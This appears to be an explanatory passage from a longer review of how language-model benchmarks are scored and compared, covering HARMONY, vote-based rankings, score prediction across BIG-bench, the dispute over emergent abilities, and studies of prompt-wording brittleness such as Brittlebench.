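BenchHub sorts questions by subject, but a model's strengths may not correspond to subjects. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) proposes HARMONY, which groups items by the model's own behavior and measures how evenly the model performs across the groups.

The method first compares every pair of items. The model assigns probabilities to possible words at each point in the correct answer, and two items count as similar if those probabilities are similar. A clustering program then sorts the items into groups, trying every number of groups from 2 to 20 and keeping the number that gives the clearest separation.

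For each group *i*, the researchers calculate the model's accuracy *a*ᵢ and the group's share of the items *w*ᵢ. The weighted mean of the accuracies, *μ*, is the model's overall accuracy. Each group then gets a closeness score:

*K*ᵢ = exp(−((*a*ᵢ − *μ*)/*b*)²)

This is 1 for a group at the overall accuracy and falls toward 0 for groups far from it. The width *b* sets how fast it falls. It is 1.4826 times the median distance of the group accuracies from their own median, with a minimum of 0.02. Multiplying closeness by size gives each group's share of the total:

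*p*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ*K*ᵢ / Σ *w*ⱼ*K*ⱼ

HARMONY is the entropy of these shares, scaled to run from 0 to 1, where *k* is the number of groups:

HARMONY = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ / log *k*

It equals 1 when all groups have equal shares and approaches 0 when one group has almost everything.

A high HARMONY value does not guarantee that the groups have similar scores. Four groups of equal size with accuracies of 90%, 80%, 60% and 50% get a HARMONY of 0.97, despite the 40-point spread. Accuracies of 75%, 72.5%, 67.5% and 65% get the same value, because *b* shrinks along with the spread. Uzunoğlu and colleagues say that they designed HARMONY to describe how performance is distributed, and that the variance measures how large the differences are.

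Group size alone can strongly affect HARMONY. If one group holds 85% of the items and three others hold 5% each, HARMONY is only 0.42 even when the model is equally accurate on all four. The average would then equal the accuracy on every group. A low value can therefore mean that the model's accuracy is uneven across groups, that the benchmark's group sizes are unequal, or both.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied the HARMONY measure to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, Phi-3 and OLMo 2 families. The benchmarks did not include BIG-bench or its descendants. HARMONY varied widely, and it tended to vary more from model to model on benchmarks where its average was low (correlation −0.79).

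They then removed items that were too similar to others. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions with high HARMONY, but shifted substantially, and often by a statistically significant amount, on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with low HARMONY. The comparison is uneven because the procedure removes more items from benchmarks with low HARMONY. By its formula, a benchmark at 0.9 loses about 7% of its items and one at 0.5 loses about 24%. Larger cuts would tend to produce larger shifts regardless of HARMONY.

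Larger models had lower HARMONY, meaning less even performance, in the Qwen and Llama families, but higher HARMONY in Gemma and OLMo. For two OLMo 2 models, HARMONY first dipped and then rose steadily during training while overall accuracy changed only slightly, so average accuracy alone would not have revealed the change in evenness.

The choice of groups remains the main weakness. The researchers' clustering recovered the expected pattern on a synthetic benchmark with four known subjects, but they acknowledge that results may depend on the similarity measure and the number of groups. Finding the groups requires the model's word probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models. For those, a tester can use a fixed grouping, such as a suite's own task list.

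### Tasks with several right answers

Suites such as BIG-Bench Extra Hard combine arithmetic, which has one right answer per question, with tasks such as choosing the funniest caption, where several answers may be defensible. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, studies what this difference does to benchmark scores. He defines a task's reliability ceiling as

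*R*\* = *I*(*X*; *Y*) / *H*(*Y*)

Here *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone sees the prompt, and *I*(*X*; *Y*) is how much of it the prompt removes. *R*\* is 1 for arithmetic, where the prompt determines the answer, and below 1 when the prompt allows several acceptable answers.

Majumdar considers a task with several acceptable answers, scored by exact match against one of them drawn at random. He proves that if every model has some chance of matching on every item, models' scores from two independent evaluations of the task can't be perfectly correlated. He infers that leaderboards are misleading when they pool such tasks with tasks that have one right answer, because strong results on the single-answer tasks can hide noisy rankings on the others.

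The proof doesn't establish how large the noise is, and in a broad suite it may be small. Suppose every item in a 200-item task has two equally good answers and a coin toss decides which one goes in the key. A model that always gives a good answer will score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. In a macro average over 23 tasks, that task's noise shrinks to 0.15 points, which could reorder models that are almost tied but would rarely change the ranking otherwise.

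The lower ceiling is a more lasting problem. In the same example, a model that never gives a bad answer would have an expected macro average of 97.8, and a reader couldn't tell the missing points from mistakes. A published suite also keeps the same answer key for years, so if the key favors some models by chance, it favors them every time the test is repeated.

Majumdar also looked at published top scores. On mathematics benchmarks where the leading models scored about the same, the best scores were nearly perfect. The leading models also scored about the same on most writing benchmarks, but well below the maximum. This fits the idea of different ceilings, though weak graders or a shared limitation of current models could produce the same pattern.

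### Ranking by votes

One alternative to averaging is to rank the models on each task and then combine the rankings, as in an election. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) proposed a set of voting rules for doing this and argued that ranking models by mean score may have created an illusion of progress. With voting, a ten-point lead on an easy task can't outweigh several narrow losses elsewhere.

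It has a cost, which Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, trace to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. Applied to benchmarks with at least three tasks and three models, it says that no method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- it works for every possible set of task rankings;
- if every task ranks A above B, so does the final ranking;
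- no single task always decides the result;
- the order of A and B depends only on how the tasks rank those two models.

The win rate, a common method that counts how often a model beats the others, fails the last condition. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks. The models rank A, B, C on four tasks, B, C, A on three, and C, A, B on two. A and B tie with 10 wins each, and C has 7. A fourth model, D, is then added. It comes third on the first four tasks, second on the next three and last on the final two, and the order of A, B and C stays the same on every task. B beats D on all nine tasks and A beats D on six, so adding D breaks the tie and puts B ahead of A by 19 wins to 16. (The paper prints 17 for A, which doesn't affect the order.)

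Averaging scores avoids this problem, because adding a model doesn't change the other models' means. Zhang and Hardt tested averages differently, by supposing that part of a task's answer key is random. This pulls every model's score toward the guessing level by the same proportion. The models' order on that task stays the same, but the gaps between them shrink, so the task has less influence on the average. They searched for the amount of noise in each task that would change the overall ranking most.

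They did this for seven benchmarks that rank by mean score, including BIG-bench Hard with 107 models. They also measured each benchmark's diversity, meaning how much the ranking of models differs from task to task. Benchmarks with more diverse tasks had less stable rankings. The correlation was 0.96 when they measured instability by the share of model pairs that swapped order, and 0.77 when they used the largest move by any one model. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six tasks ranked models very differently, one of the 100 models could move about 85 places. On SuperGLUE, a language-understanding suite with more similar tasks, the largest move was about 9 places among 28 models.

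These are worst cases, because the search could randomize 99% of a task's labels, which almost removes the task from the suite. But the trade-off is hard to avoid. If every task ranks the models identically, any set of positive weights gives the same overall order, but when the rankings differ, the order can depend on the weights. A suite like BIG-bench is meant to cover different skills, so some dependence on the weights follows from its purpose.

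Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, reply that Arrow's theorem covers every possible set of rankings, while real benchmarks may produce only sets that can be combined without contradiction. They treat different measures of the same model, such as accuracy, speed and answer length, as the voters. On MMLU's formal logic questions, at least two of these three measures rank GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4, which forms a cycle. They searched through combinations of models and measures and found such cycles in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

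Majority voting gives a consistent order, without circles, if the rankings are "single-peaked". This means the models can be arranged in a line so that, on each measure, one model does best and the others do progressively worse in either direction away from it. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and in 1,426 of them (41%), the condition held for all 57 subjects. That share doesn't carry over to BIG-bench, where the rankings would come from tasks instead of measures, but the same check would identify groups of models that majority voting can rank consistently even though the tasks disagree.

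## Whether scores can be predicted across tasks and model sizes

A single task profile can look erratic, but researchers can test whether scores follow a broader pattern by hiding some of the scores in a large collection of past results, predicting them from the rest, and measuring the error. If the predictions are close, performance is more regular than individual failures suggest.

### Predicting missing BIG-bench scores

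Ye and colleagues trained several kinds of program to predict BIG-bench scores, using 56,143 records of runs. The records cover 51 models from six families, including GPT-3, PaLM and Gopher, on 313 subtasks. Each record gives the model's family, its number of parameters (the adjustable values it learns, a rough measure of its size), the subtask, the number of solved examples in the prompt, and the score. The programs predicted the score from the other entries.

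They judged the predictions by *R*², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain:

*R*² = 1 − Σ (predicted − actual)² / Σ (average − actual)²

Perfect predictions get 1, and guessing the overall average every time gets 0.

With a random tenth of the records hidden, a small neural network predicted the missing scores with an *R*² of 0.95 and a typical error of 5 points out of 100. That test is fairly easy, because the training data often included the same model on the same task with a different number of examples. The hardest test hid every score that a chosen group of model families had earned on a chosen group of tasks, so the training data included those families and those tasks but never paired them. *R*² fell to 0.86 and the typical error rose to 8 points.

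The table compares the network with a much simpler method that adds one number for the model and one for the task to the overall average. The last column shows how well the network's predictions tracked the actual scores within each task, averaged over tasks.

| Hidden scores | Simple sum, *R*² | Network, *R*² | Network, correlation within tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random records | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
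| All records of a model on a task | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| All records of a family on a task | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| A group of families on a group of tasks | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.62 |

The last column matters most to someone choosing a model. BIG-bench tasks differ greatly in difficulty, so a program can explain much of the variation in scores just by learning which tasks are easy. Predicting which model will do better on a given task is harder, and the correlation for those predictions was only 0.62 in the hardest test.

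Larger models' scores were also harder to predict. When the researchers hid all scores of the largest GPT-3 model, *R*² was 0.70. When they did the same for the largest PaLM model, *R*² was 0.15, with a typical error of 27 points. Adding a tenth of that model's scores to the training records raised *R*² to 0.68. Records of smaller models were therefore a poor substitute for even a few results from a new, larger model.

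These models date from 2020 to 2022, and none is a reasoning model. Predictable task scores also don't show whether a model is brittle to wording. A program could predict a score of 60% exactly even if rewording the items changed which 60% the model got right.

### How few tasks are enough

If scores are this regular, a tester may not need to run every task. Ye and colleagues looked for small sets of tasks that would best let their network predict a new model family's scores on the rest of BIG-bench. They drew 5,000 random sets of each size, kept the one that worked best for one family, and tested it on other families. In their data, a set of 8 subtasks found this way was as informative as the 24 subtasks of BIG-bench Hard, and so were random sets of 16.

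Variety among the selected tasks was important. Grouping similar tasks and taking one from the middle of each group worked about as well as the search, or better, although this method was not designed to directly optimize prediction accuracy.

Using BIG-bench Hard to predict scores on other tasks can even reverse the ranking of two models. In a comparison of the GPT-3 model labeled "Large" with a 2-billion-parameter model from Google's BIG-G family, the scores predicted from BIG-bench Hard had the BIG-G model winning on 20.1% of tasks and losing on 9.8%, with ties on the rest. In the actual scores, it won on 14.3% and lost on 30.4%. BIG-bench Hard is not a representative sample of the full suite, so a score on it is weak evidence about the many tasks left out.

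### A common factor behind many scores

The simple sum in the table gives each model one number for all tasks, and it explained 71% of the variation when the hidden records were random. Factor analysis develops this idea. It looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that explain why scores on different tasks rise and fall together. With one factor, the model is

score = task average + loading × level + remainder

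Each model has a level on the factor, and each task has a loading, which measures how strongly scores on that task depend on the model's level. The remainder is the part of each score that the factor doesn't explain. A program chooses the levels and loadings that best fit the scores.

In this invented example, the task averages are 75, 55 and 20, and the loadings are 8 for counting, 10 for logic and 3 for captions.

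| Model | Level | Counting | Logic | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 59 | 35 | 10 |
| B | −1 | 67 | 45 | 21 |
| C | 1 | 83 | 65 | 27 |
| D | 2 | 91 | 75 | 22 |

The factor predicts the counting and logic scores exactly. For captions, it predicts 14, 17, 23 and 26, each 4 points off. Across all three tasks, it explains 96% of the variation around the task averages. It explains only 58% of the variation in captions, where model C scores higher than the generally stronger model D.

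Model D scores 91 on counting and only 22 on captions, which is compatible with a strong common factor because each task's average is subtracted before the factor is extracted. The factor describes how models differ from one another on the same task. The gaps between one model's scores on different tasks come mostly from the task averages, which the factor leaves out. A strong common factor is therefore not evidence that a model is equally good at every task.

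A common factor explains part of the variation in models' benchmark scores, but a sizable part remains. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reviews a study by Sun and Wang (2025) that covered 4,569 models on six benchmarks, including BIG-bench Hard, and 1,186 models on six others. In the larger set, BIG-bench Hard and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, were the most closely related to the other abilities. Mathematical reasoning and truthfulness were more independent and sometimes had a negative relationship with general reasoning.

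### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability. Few models have been tested on all 41, so Epoch AI uses the scores of models tested on two benchmarks to work out which is harder. It can then compare a model tested on only one of them with a model tested on only the other.

The method comes from item response theory, which designers of school exams use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI estimates a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the underlying model, which places both on a single scale. An S-shaped curve links them to the expected score:

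expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

The slope *a* measures how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If a benchmark has a slope of 0.2 and a difficulty of 150, models with capabilities of 145, 150 and 155 should score 27%, 50% and 73%. On an easier benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 130, they should score 95%, 98% and 99%. The easier benchmark barely separates the models, but the harder one still does, so the index can keep comparing models after individual benchmarks saturate.

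The index also has an uncertainty range. In a table Epoch AI published with models up to June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro has an index of 161.3 (range 158.4 to 170.3) and Claude Fable 5 has 161.0 (158.2 to 169.2). These ranges overlap too much to tell which model is more capable.

Because the method assumes a single scale, it can't show whether a model is unusually strong or weak at particular tasks. Epoch AI converts each index value into an expected score on every benchmark, and one model's expected scores vary widely, but its actual scores can differ from them. In the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2 have nearly equal index values, 146.2 and 146.6. On General365, DeepSeek scored 1 point higher than Gemini in semantic interference but 14 points higher in optimal strategy, and no single number could predict both gaps. In another analysis, Epoch AI found evidence of a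 second dimension in benchmark scores, which it calls "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models.

### Sudden jumps in ability

Prediction from smaller models fails if an ability appears suddenly at a certain size. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores stay near chance up to some model size and then rise well above it. On a BIG-bench arithmetic task with three-digit sums, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. For LaMDA, a Google family, the jump came at 68 billion. Such a jump is a difference between models, not brittleness in any one of them, but it limits how well a developer can predict the next model's task scores from those of older models.

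Wei and colleagues sorted all 210 BIG-bench tasks by how scores changed with model size. They listed 67 tasks as emergent, 58 on which scores rose smoothly, and 45 on which no model beat guessing. The other 40 fit none of these groups, for example because scores were unrelated to size or the task had too few items. Of the 23 tasks in BIG-bench Hard, nine were emergent, four had smoothly rising scores, six had no model that beat guessing, and four fit none of these groups.

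In 2022, the tasks on which scores stayed flat as model size increased included Navigate and Web of Lies. This limit did not last, since leading models averaged above 90% on BIG-bench Hard by 2025.

Labeling a task as emergent involves judgment, because two of the researchers decided by eye what counted as near-random performance. The researchers found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent. Mathematics and arithmetic had a fairly low share of emergent tasks, although some of the best-known early examples of emergence were arithmetic problems.

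Factors other than size also affected whether a model beat random guessing. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did so, while the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models, with 175 and 137 billion, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this.

Ye and colleagues found emergent tasks nearly as predictable as the others. On random splits, *R*² was 0.94 for emergent tasks and 0.95 for the rest, and a modified arithmetic task with a sharp jump was among the easiest to predict. This doesn't refute Wei and colleagues, who were writing about extrapolation from smaller models, because the network's training data probably included the same jump in another model or with another number of examples. When the training data had no records of a model family on a task, the network sometimes predicted jumps that never happened.

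### How all-or-nothing scoring can create a jump

Many BIG-bench tasks give credit only if the whole answer is right. If an answer needs *n* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a fully correct answer is *p*ⁿ. For ten steps:

| Accuracy per step | Whole answer correct | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5.0 |
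| 80% | 10.7% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1.0 |
| 95% | 59.9% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 0.1 |

Raising the accuracy per step from 80% to 95% lifts the score from about 11% to 60%. Raising accuracy from 50% to 80%, an increase twice as large, adds only 11 points. A graph of whole-answer scores would stay flat for a long stretch and then jump, even though the model had improved steadily.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in 2023 in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* According to Berti and colleagues, Schaeffer's team rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting the edits needed to turn the model's answer into the right one, and the sharp jumps became mostly smooth curves. They also generated more test questions, because a model with low accuracy can score zero on a small test. A model that solves 0.1% of problems has a 90% chance of getting none right on a 100-question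 test.

Published results for three-digit addition show that the scoring method can change how accuracy appears to grow with model size. Berti and colleagues cite accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. Accuracy rose by about 6 points per doubling in size between the smaller two models and by 19 points per doubling after that, so progress seems to speed up. If each answer has three digits and the model has the same independent chance of getting each one right, the accuracy per digit would be 22%, 43% and 93%. By this rough calculation, accuracy per digit rises by 19 points per doubling and then by 13, so progress no longer speeds up.

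Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also surveyed the scoring methods used in BIG-bench and found no emergent abilities under most of them. For each task, they divided the gap between the highest and lowest scores by the median gap between scores at consecutive model sizes, and they counted an ability as emergent only if the result was above 100. Berti and colleagues object to this threshold. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5, despite a 70-point jump between the last two.

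They also question whether counting the edits needed to correct an answer measures arithmetic ability. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. An answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit, so it gets most of the credit, but it is off by 7,000. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the dispute is partly about which metric reflects mastery of the task. Someone who needs correct sums has good reason to care about whole answers, and by that measure the jump is real, even if partial credit would have given warning of it.

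Averaging over items can produce a similar effect. Berti and colleagues describe work by Wu and Lo (2024), who sorted questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. If, for example, the easy half of a test falls from 60% to 50% while the hard half rises from 20% to 30%, the average stays at 40%. Once both halves improve, the average starts to rise, and the change looks sudden.

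### Jumps that remain under smoother scoring

All-or-nothing scoring of long answers can't explain every sudden jump in scores, because some tasks that show a jump are multiple choice and don't require a model to get a series of steps right. Wei and colleagues had already raised and tested the scoring explanation in 2022. On three tasks with written answers, the jump remained under every metric that BIG-bench offered, including several that give partial credit.

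They then looked at the probabilities that LaMDA models assigned to the correct answers on six emergent tasks. These probabilities rose with model size even while accuracy stayed near the guessing level, so the smaller models were making progress that couldn't be seen in their accuracy. But the researchers couldn't use the probabilities to predict when accuracy would start to rise.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by training loss instead of size. Training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of its training text. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them repeatedly during training on 12 datasets. Models of different sizes got about the same scores when they had the same loss.

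On eight of the datasets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which contain exam questions and mathematical word problems in the two languages, scores stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. The 2.2 threshold applies only to this training text and setup, because losses from different text collections aren't comparable.

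To test the scoring explanation, Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions with two smooth metrics, the probability the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. The turning point remained with both metrics.

A model's Brier score can improve even when the model has learned nothing about the questions. On a four-option test where each letter is correct equally often, a model that always puts 100% on option A scores 1.5, while one that always puts 25% on each option scores 0.75. Neither model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so only scores below 0.75 indicate real progress.

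Du and colleagues reinterpreted four BIG-bench tasks on which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had found smooth Brier curves. They estimated that only the largest model beat guessing on these tasks, and that the smaller models' scores improved without doing so. This estimate depends on their guess about how the earlier team had scaled the scores. They also ran their own models on three BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, and saw turning points there too.

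The two sides partly describe different things. Du and colleagues found that scores stay at the guessing level up to a certain point and then climb gradually. Their results support a sudden start to improvement more than a sudden jump from failure to success. All-or-nothing scoring can make the climb look steeper than it is.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Newer work suggests that chance in training may produce some of the jumps. Training starts from random values, and different values can lead to different results. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that, on some tasks, otherwise identical models split into a group that learns the task and a group that doesn't. The split remained under a continuous metric, so scoring thresholds alone did not create it.

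According to Berti and colleagues, the experiments used 200 to 250 small models at each size, trained on counting and addition, and 80 versions of two Qwen2.5 models. The chance that a model would be in the successful group rose smoothly with size. If successful models score 90% and the others 10%, and the chance of success rises from 20% to 50% to 80% over three sizes, the average score rises steadily from 26% to 50% to 74%. But a developer who trains one model of each size will see only scores of 10% or 90%, and may see a sudden jump. Because large models are expensive, developers rarely train several copies, and most published curves have one model per size.

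Other experiments found abrupt changes without all-or-nothing scoring. In a 2025 study that Berti and colleagues review, Gu and co-workers trained models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. Below a certain share of biographies, or below a certain model size, the models memorized almost none of them. The transition also appeared in a continuous measure of prediction error. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures of small models, including word length and vocabulary. Both studies used small-scale or specially built settings, and neither tested the varied reasoning tasks in BIG-bench.

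Loss is less closely tied to ability than Du and colleagues' results suggested. Elhady and colleagues (2025), again as reviewed by Berti and colleagues, continued training a Llama 2 model on text in Basque, Arabic or Indonesian. One version was trained only on the new language, and another also on some English. The two predicted text in the new language almost equally well, but their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven points. In Basque, the score of the version trained with English jumped eight points partway through training, while the other version's score never made such a jump. Loss may predict scores well only when the training data stay the same.

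Sun and Wang's analysis of thousands of models is the strongest evidence for gradual change. It found no sharp transition as model size increased on any of its twelve benchmarks, which included BIG-bench Hard. The score curves were continuous but often wavy, and gains became unpredictable beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones.

This result doesn't rule out jumps within a model family. If a hundred families each jumped at a different size, their combined curve would still rise gradually. Sun and Wang's fitting method also favors smooth curves. Their result describes models as a whole well, but a developer planning the next model in one family needs to know how scores change within that family.

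Some researchers think score curves can't show whether an ability is emergent. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), whose view Berti and colleagues largely adopt, argue that an ability is emergent only if the network has reorganized internally in a way that explains the new behavior. By that standard, most of the abilities on Wei and colleagues' list remain untested. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

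## Experiments that change only the wording or format

Researchers test for brittleness by changing only the wording or format of items with known answers, running the model on each version, and counting how often its answer switches between right and wrong. This compares each item with itself, so differences in difficulty between items can't explain the changes.

A tester can change the layout of the prompt (colons, capital letters, line breaks), the instruction that explains the task, or the text of the question. Studies disagree partly because they change different things.

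### Early tests of layouts and instructions

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the prompt layout. They wrote a small grammar that generates equivalent layouts, for example by putting the label "Passage" in capitals or replacing the colon after it. For each of 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, they tried ten random layouts and measured the spread, the gap between the best and worst accuracy.

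The median spread in accuracy across layouts was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. The effect persisted in larger models, with more solved examples, and after training to follow instructions. No layout was good for every model. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points in one layout, there was a 14% chance that it would lose by at least 2 points in another.

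*State of What Art?* reworded the instructions, including those of 15 tasks from BIG-bench Hard. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the new versions and a person removed the faulty ones, which left about 175 per task. The researchers ran 11 open models on 100 items under each instruction and checked whether the instructions ranked the models in the same order. Their measure, Kendall's *W*, is

*W* = 12 Σ (*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)² / [*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)]

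where *m* instructions each rank *n* models, *R*ᵢ is the sum of model *i*'s ranks, and *R̄* is the average of those sums. *W* is 1 if every instruction gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. If two instructions rank three models A, B, C and A, C, B, the sums are 2, 5 and 5, and *W* is 0.75.

On BIG-bench Hard, *W* ranged from 0.63 for movie recommendations to 0.87 for the sports task, so the rankings agreed fairly well overall. Some pairs of instructions still produced very different rankings. On one task, T0pp ranked first under one instruction and ninth under another. *W* varied more on BIG-bench Lite, from 0.32 to 0.91 across 14 tasks. The choice of instruction made a statistically significant difference on 11 of the 15 BIG-bench Hard tasks and 7 of the 14 BIG-bench Lite tasks.

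Accuracy was much less stable on the third set of tasks in that paper, which were simple word puzzles. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in a request for a word without a certain letter lowered the accuracy of one Flan-T5 model by 28 points and raised that of a larger one by 46. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B scored 74% with its best instruction and 17% on average across instructions. The researchers recommend reporting the best score for developers who will choose a single prompt, and the average for anyone who wants to know how well the model performs when the wording varies.

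In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) asked 36 graduate students to write new task instructions, then compared these with instructions used in the models' training. The unfamiliar instructions lowered average accuracy across MMLU and three types of BIG-bench Lite task by 2.2 to 5.6 points, depending on the model. Some drops were much larger, such as Alpaca-7B's fall from 32.1% to 16.4% on classifying text into several categories.

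Sun and colleagues also gave the largest Flan-T5 model instructions from its training data that were written for a different task. On seven BIG-bench datasets, it did better with these than with correct instructions it had not seen. The model had apparently learned to connect certain phrases with certain kinds of answer, and to rely on those phrases more than on the instruction's meaning.

Most of these models are small, and all date from 2023 or earlier, so newer models need to be tested separately. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still describes prompt sensitivity as well documented, but one of its examples is also a 2023 model, Llama-2-70B-chat, whose scores with its best and worst prompts differed by 45 points.

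### Brittlebench

The broadest recent test, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, October 2026), covered Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. It used six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of science questions unrelated to ARC Prize's puzzles. It also tested two of the open models on coding problems from HumanEval and grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. None of these benchmarks comes from BIG-bench, so the results apply to BIG-bench only by analogy.

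The perturbations fall into four groups:

- Word changes add typos or extra spaces, split or merge words, or delete common words such as "of".
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Augmentation adds text, such as a persona for the model to adopt or an emotional appeal.
- Paraphrasing has GPT-4o reword the question.

The researchers had GPT-5 check whether the four riskiest word changes preserved meaning in 2,400 pairs of original and altered questions. It found five failures, a pass rate of 99.8%. Three experts judged a smaller sample, and their judgments matched GPT-5's 94% of the time. The failures came from changes that damaged important words, such as splitting "greater than" or deleting the "of" in a quantity.

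This check shows that a careful reader could still answer the question, but not that the altered version is as easy to read as the original. In the standard typo setting, each word has a 50% chance of being altered, and each letter in an altered word has a 50% chance of being changed. Such text is harder for people to read too, so some of the drop may come from the added difficulty.

### Splitting the variance

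A change in average accuracy can miss brittleness completely. Suppose two models answer four items under four wordings each, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Item | Model A, wordings 1–4 | A's average | Model B, wordings 1–4 | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 1 0 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 | 0 0 1 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 1 0 1 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 1 0 1 | 0.5 |

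Model A always solves the same two items, but whether model B solves an item depends on how the question is worded. Both models score 50% under every wording, so a leaderboard would show them as equal and stable.

Romanou and colleagues separate the two cases by splitting the variance of the 1s and 0s:

total variance = variance of the item averages + average variance within each item

The variance between items is large when some items are reliably easy for the model and others reliably hard. The variance within items is large when rewording changes whether the model gets an item right. Models A and B both have a total variance of 0.25, but all of A's is between items and all of B's is within items. The brittleness score is the within-item variance divided by the total, which gives 0% for A and 100% for B.

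The score was about 50% for most of the open models. It was lower for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, but still above 25%. It exceeded 50% on MMLU and GPQA and was lower on the other four benchmarks.

A high brittleness score doesn't mean that a model is unstable, because the score is a share of total variance and can rise when that total is small. Suppose a model answers 100 items under four wordings, solves 92 of them every time, and misses each of the other eight under just one wording. Its accuracy is 98%, and its brittleness score is 77%. A second model always solves 50 items, always misses 30, and solves the remaining 20 under two of the four wordings. Its accuracy is 60% and its brittleness score is 21%, although rewording affects more than twice as many of its items. The score is therefore a poor way to compare models with very different accuracies.

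Each model answered each version once, so the part within items also includes run-to-run noise. Romanou and colleagues therefore call it an upper limit on the effect of wording.

### How far the scores fell

The table shows each model's average score on the six multiple-choice benchmarks with no solved examples in the prompt, then the number of points it lost under the most harmful perturbation in each group.

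| Model | Original score | Word changes | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
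| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word changes lowered every model's score by a similar amount, regardless of the model's size. Padding sharply lowered the scores of some open models but hardly affected the two commercial ones. Paraphrasing did little harm except to GPT-5, and it slightly raised the scores of the two Llama 3.1 models.

Reporting the worst case in each group makes the effects look larger than they typically are. Across all six word changes, Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 3.2 points and GPT-5 lost 5.5. The losses also varied a lot between benchmarks. For the most harmful word change, the 95% interval was 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5, so the table isn't enough to conclude that GPT-5 is more brittle than Claude.

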